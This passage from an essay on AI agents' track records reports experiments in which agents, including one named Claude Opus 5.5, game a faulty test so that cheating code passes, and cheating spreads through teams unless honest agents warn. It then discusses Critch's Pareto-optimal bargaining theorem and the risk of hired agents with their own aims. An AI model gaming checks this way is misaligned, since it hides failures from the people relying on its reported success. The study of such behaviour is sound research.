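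A reputation system based on accepted work would have made matters worse in these experiments. The automatic check accepted only code that passed the tests, so cheating counted as success and honest work as failure. Claude Opus 5.5 would have had the worst record.

The timing of warnings mattered too. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

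The experiments show that an agent's record from working alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. They don't show how often cheating breaks out in real use, because all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Whether good forecasters should choose the goals

Even if all four premises hold and an agent's record shows that its future forecasts will be excellent, its accuracy is not evidence that its aims are good. This matters because many decisions depend on what people want as well as on forecasts. However, a theorem seems to imply that more accurate agents should have more influence over aims.

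It comes from Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a later version. Two parties with different goals and different beliefs build a machine to act for both. They want its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, as each judges by its own beliefs. Critch proves that after a series of observations h, the machine must choose the action that maximises

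w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the parties' starting priorities, P₁(h) is the probability the first party assigned in advance to what the machine has since seen, given the machine's own actions, and E₁ is how well the first party would then expect the action to serve its goals. The second party's terms are defined the same way. A party's priority is therefore multiplied by how well it predicted events, just as a bettor's wealth is in a market of Kelly bettors.

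The proof uses the fact that the machine can choose at random between policies, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the two parties' initial expectations. Each party's initial expectation is a sum over everything the machine might see, with each possibility's term multiplied by the probability that party gives it. The machine's choice after seeing h affects only the terms for h, which already include P₁(h) and P₂(h).

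Critch illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they always split the cake, each gets 20. If Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Suppose they start with equal priority. If the robot sees red, Alice's priority rises to 90%, and the robot should give her the whole cake whenever her priority is above two thirds. No fixed priorities would lead the robot to give Alice the red cake and Bob the green one.

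The colour has nothing to do with who deserves the cake. Both parties agree to the bet because each expects to win, but they can't both be right. The policy is optimal only according to their own conflicting beliefs. If red and green are equally likely, each party gets 15 on average from the bet, less than the 20 from splitting. Whatever the colour, their total value is 30 under the bet and 40 under the split.

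The shift can become extreme over many observations. If one party forecasts 60% for events that happen 60% of the time and the other forecasts 50%, the first party's priority typically rises from one half to 99.8% after 300 observations. The machine would then give almost no weight to the second party's goals because of a ten-point difference in forecasts.

In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Demski applies the theorem to a coalition of agents that choose a joint policy. He interprets it to mean that the members bet their weight in the coalition by the Kelly rule. He finds this strange because he justifies the rule mainly by logarithmic utility and sees no general reason why coalition weight should have logarithmic value. Small changes in weight often have no effect, while crossing a threshold can change the whole plan. In the cake example, any priority between one third and two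 thirds leads to an equal split. A self-interested member would ignore bets that keep the priority within that range and think carefully about bets that could move it outside, but the Kelly rule does not account for such thresholds.

Demski concludes that the bets make sense for the coalition, though not necessarily for each member, and he calls them altruistic. He also warns against treating coalition weight as money, since it works more like an exchange rate between members' goals than something they spend to get things done.

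Critch lists other limits. The theorem doesn't determine the starting priorities, and a policy that serves only one party also counts as Pareto-optimal. The parties must know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If they have the same beliefs, their priorities never change. They may also have reasons to misstate their beliefs or goals when negotiating.

Critch also points out that the formula is mathematically the same as assuming that one party is right about both the facts and the goals, and using observations to find out which one. He calls this link between facts and goals a fiction. It is a mathematical way to describe a bargain, and gives no reason to think that better forecasters have better goals.

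The argument for letting influence over goals follow forecasting success therefore rests on honouring agreements. If two companies knowingly accept such a bet when they build a shared system, the system should probably keep to it, but people who never agreed to the bet have no such reason to accept the result. A party may also forecast better only because it can afford more data, which doesn't give it a better claim to have its goals served. For a system that affects many people, it seems safer to use track records to decide whose probabilities to use and to set the weight of each person's goals separately, for instance by a vote or a fixed rule. This rules out bets like Alice and Bob's, but it keeps people from losing their say in the system's goals because others had a run of good forecasts.

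The theorem gives even less support for letting the goals of AI agents that an operator hires influence decisions. The parties in the theorem are the people or organisations that the machine serves. A hired agent's forecasts can help those people decide, but the agent has no agreement with them about whose goals count. If the agent has aims of its own, an excellent record makes those aims more dangerous, because the operator is more likely to act on its advice.
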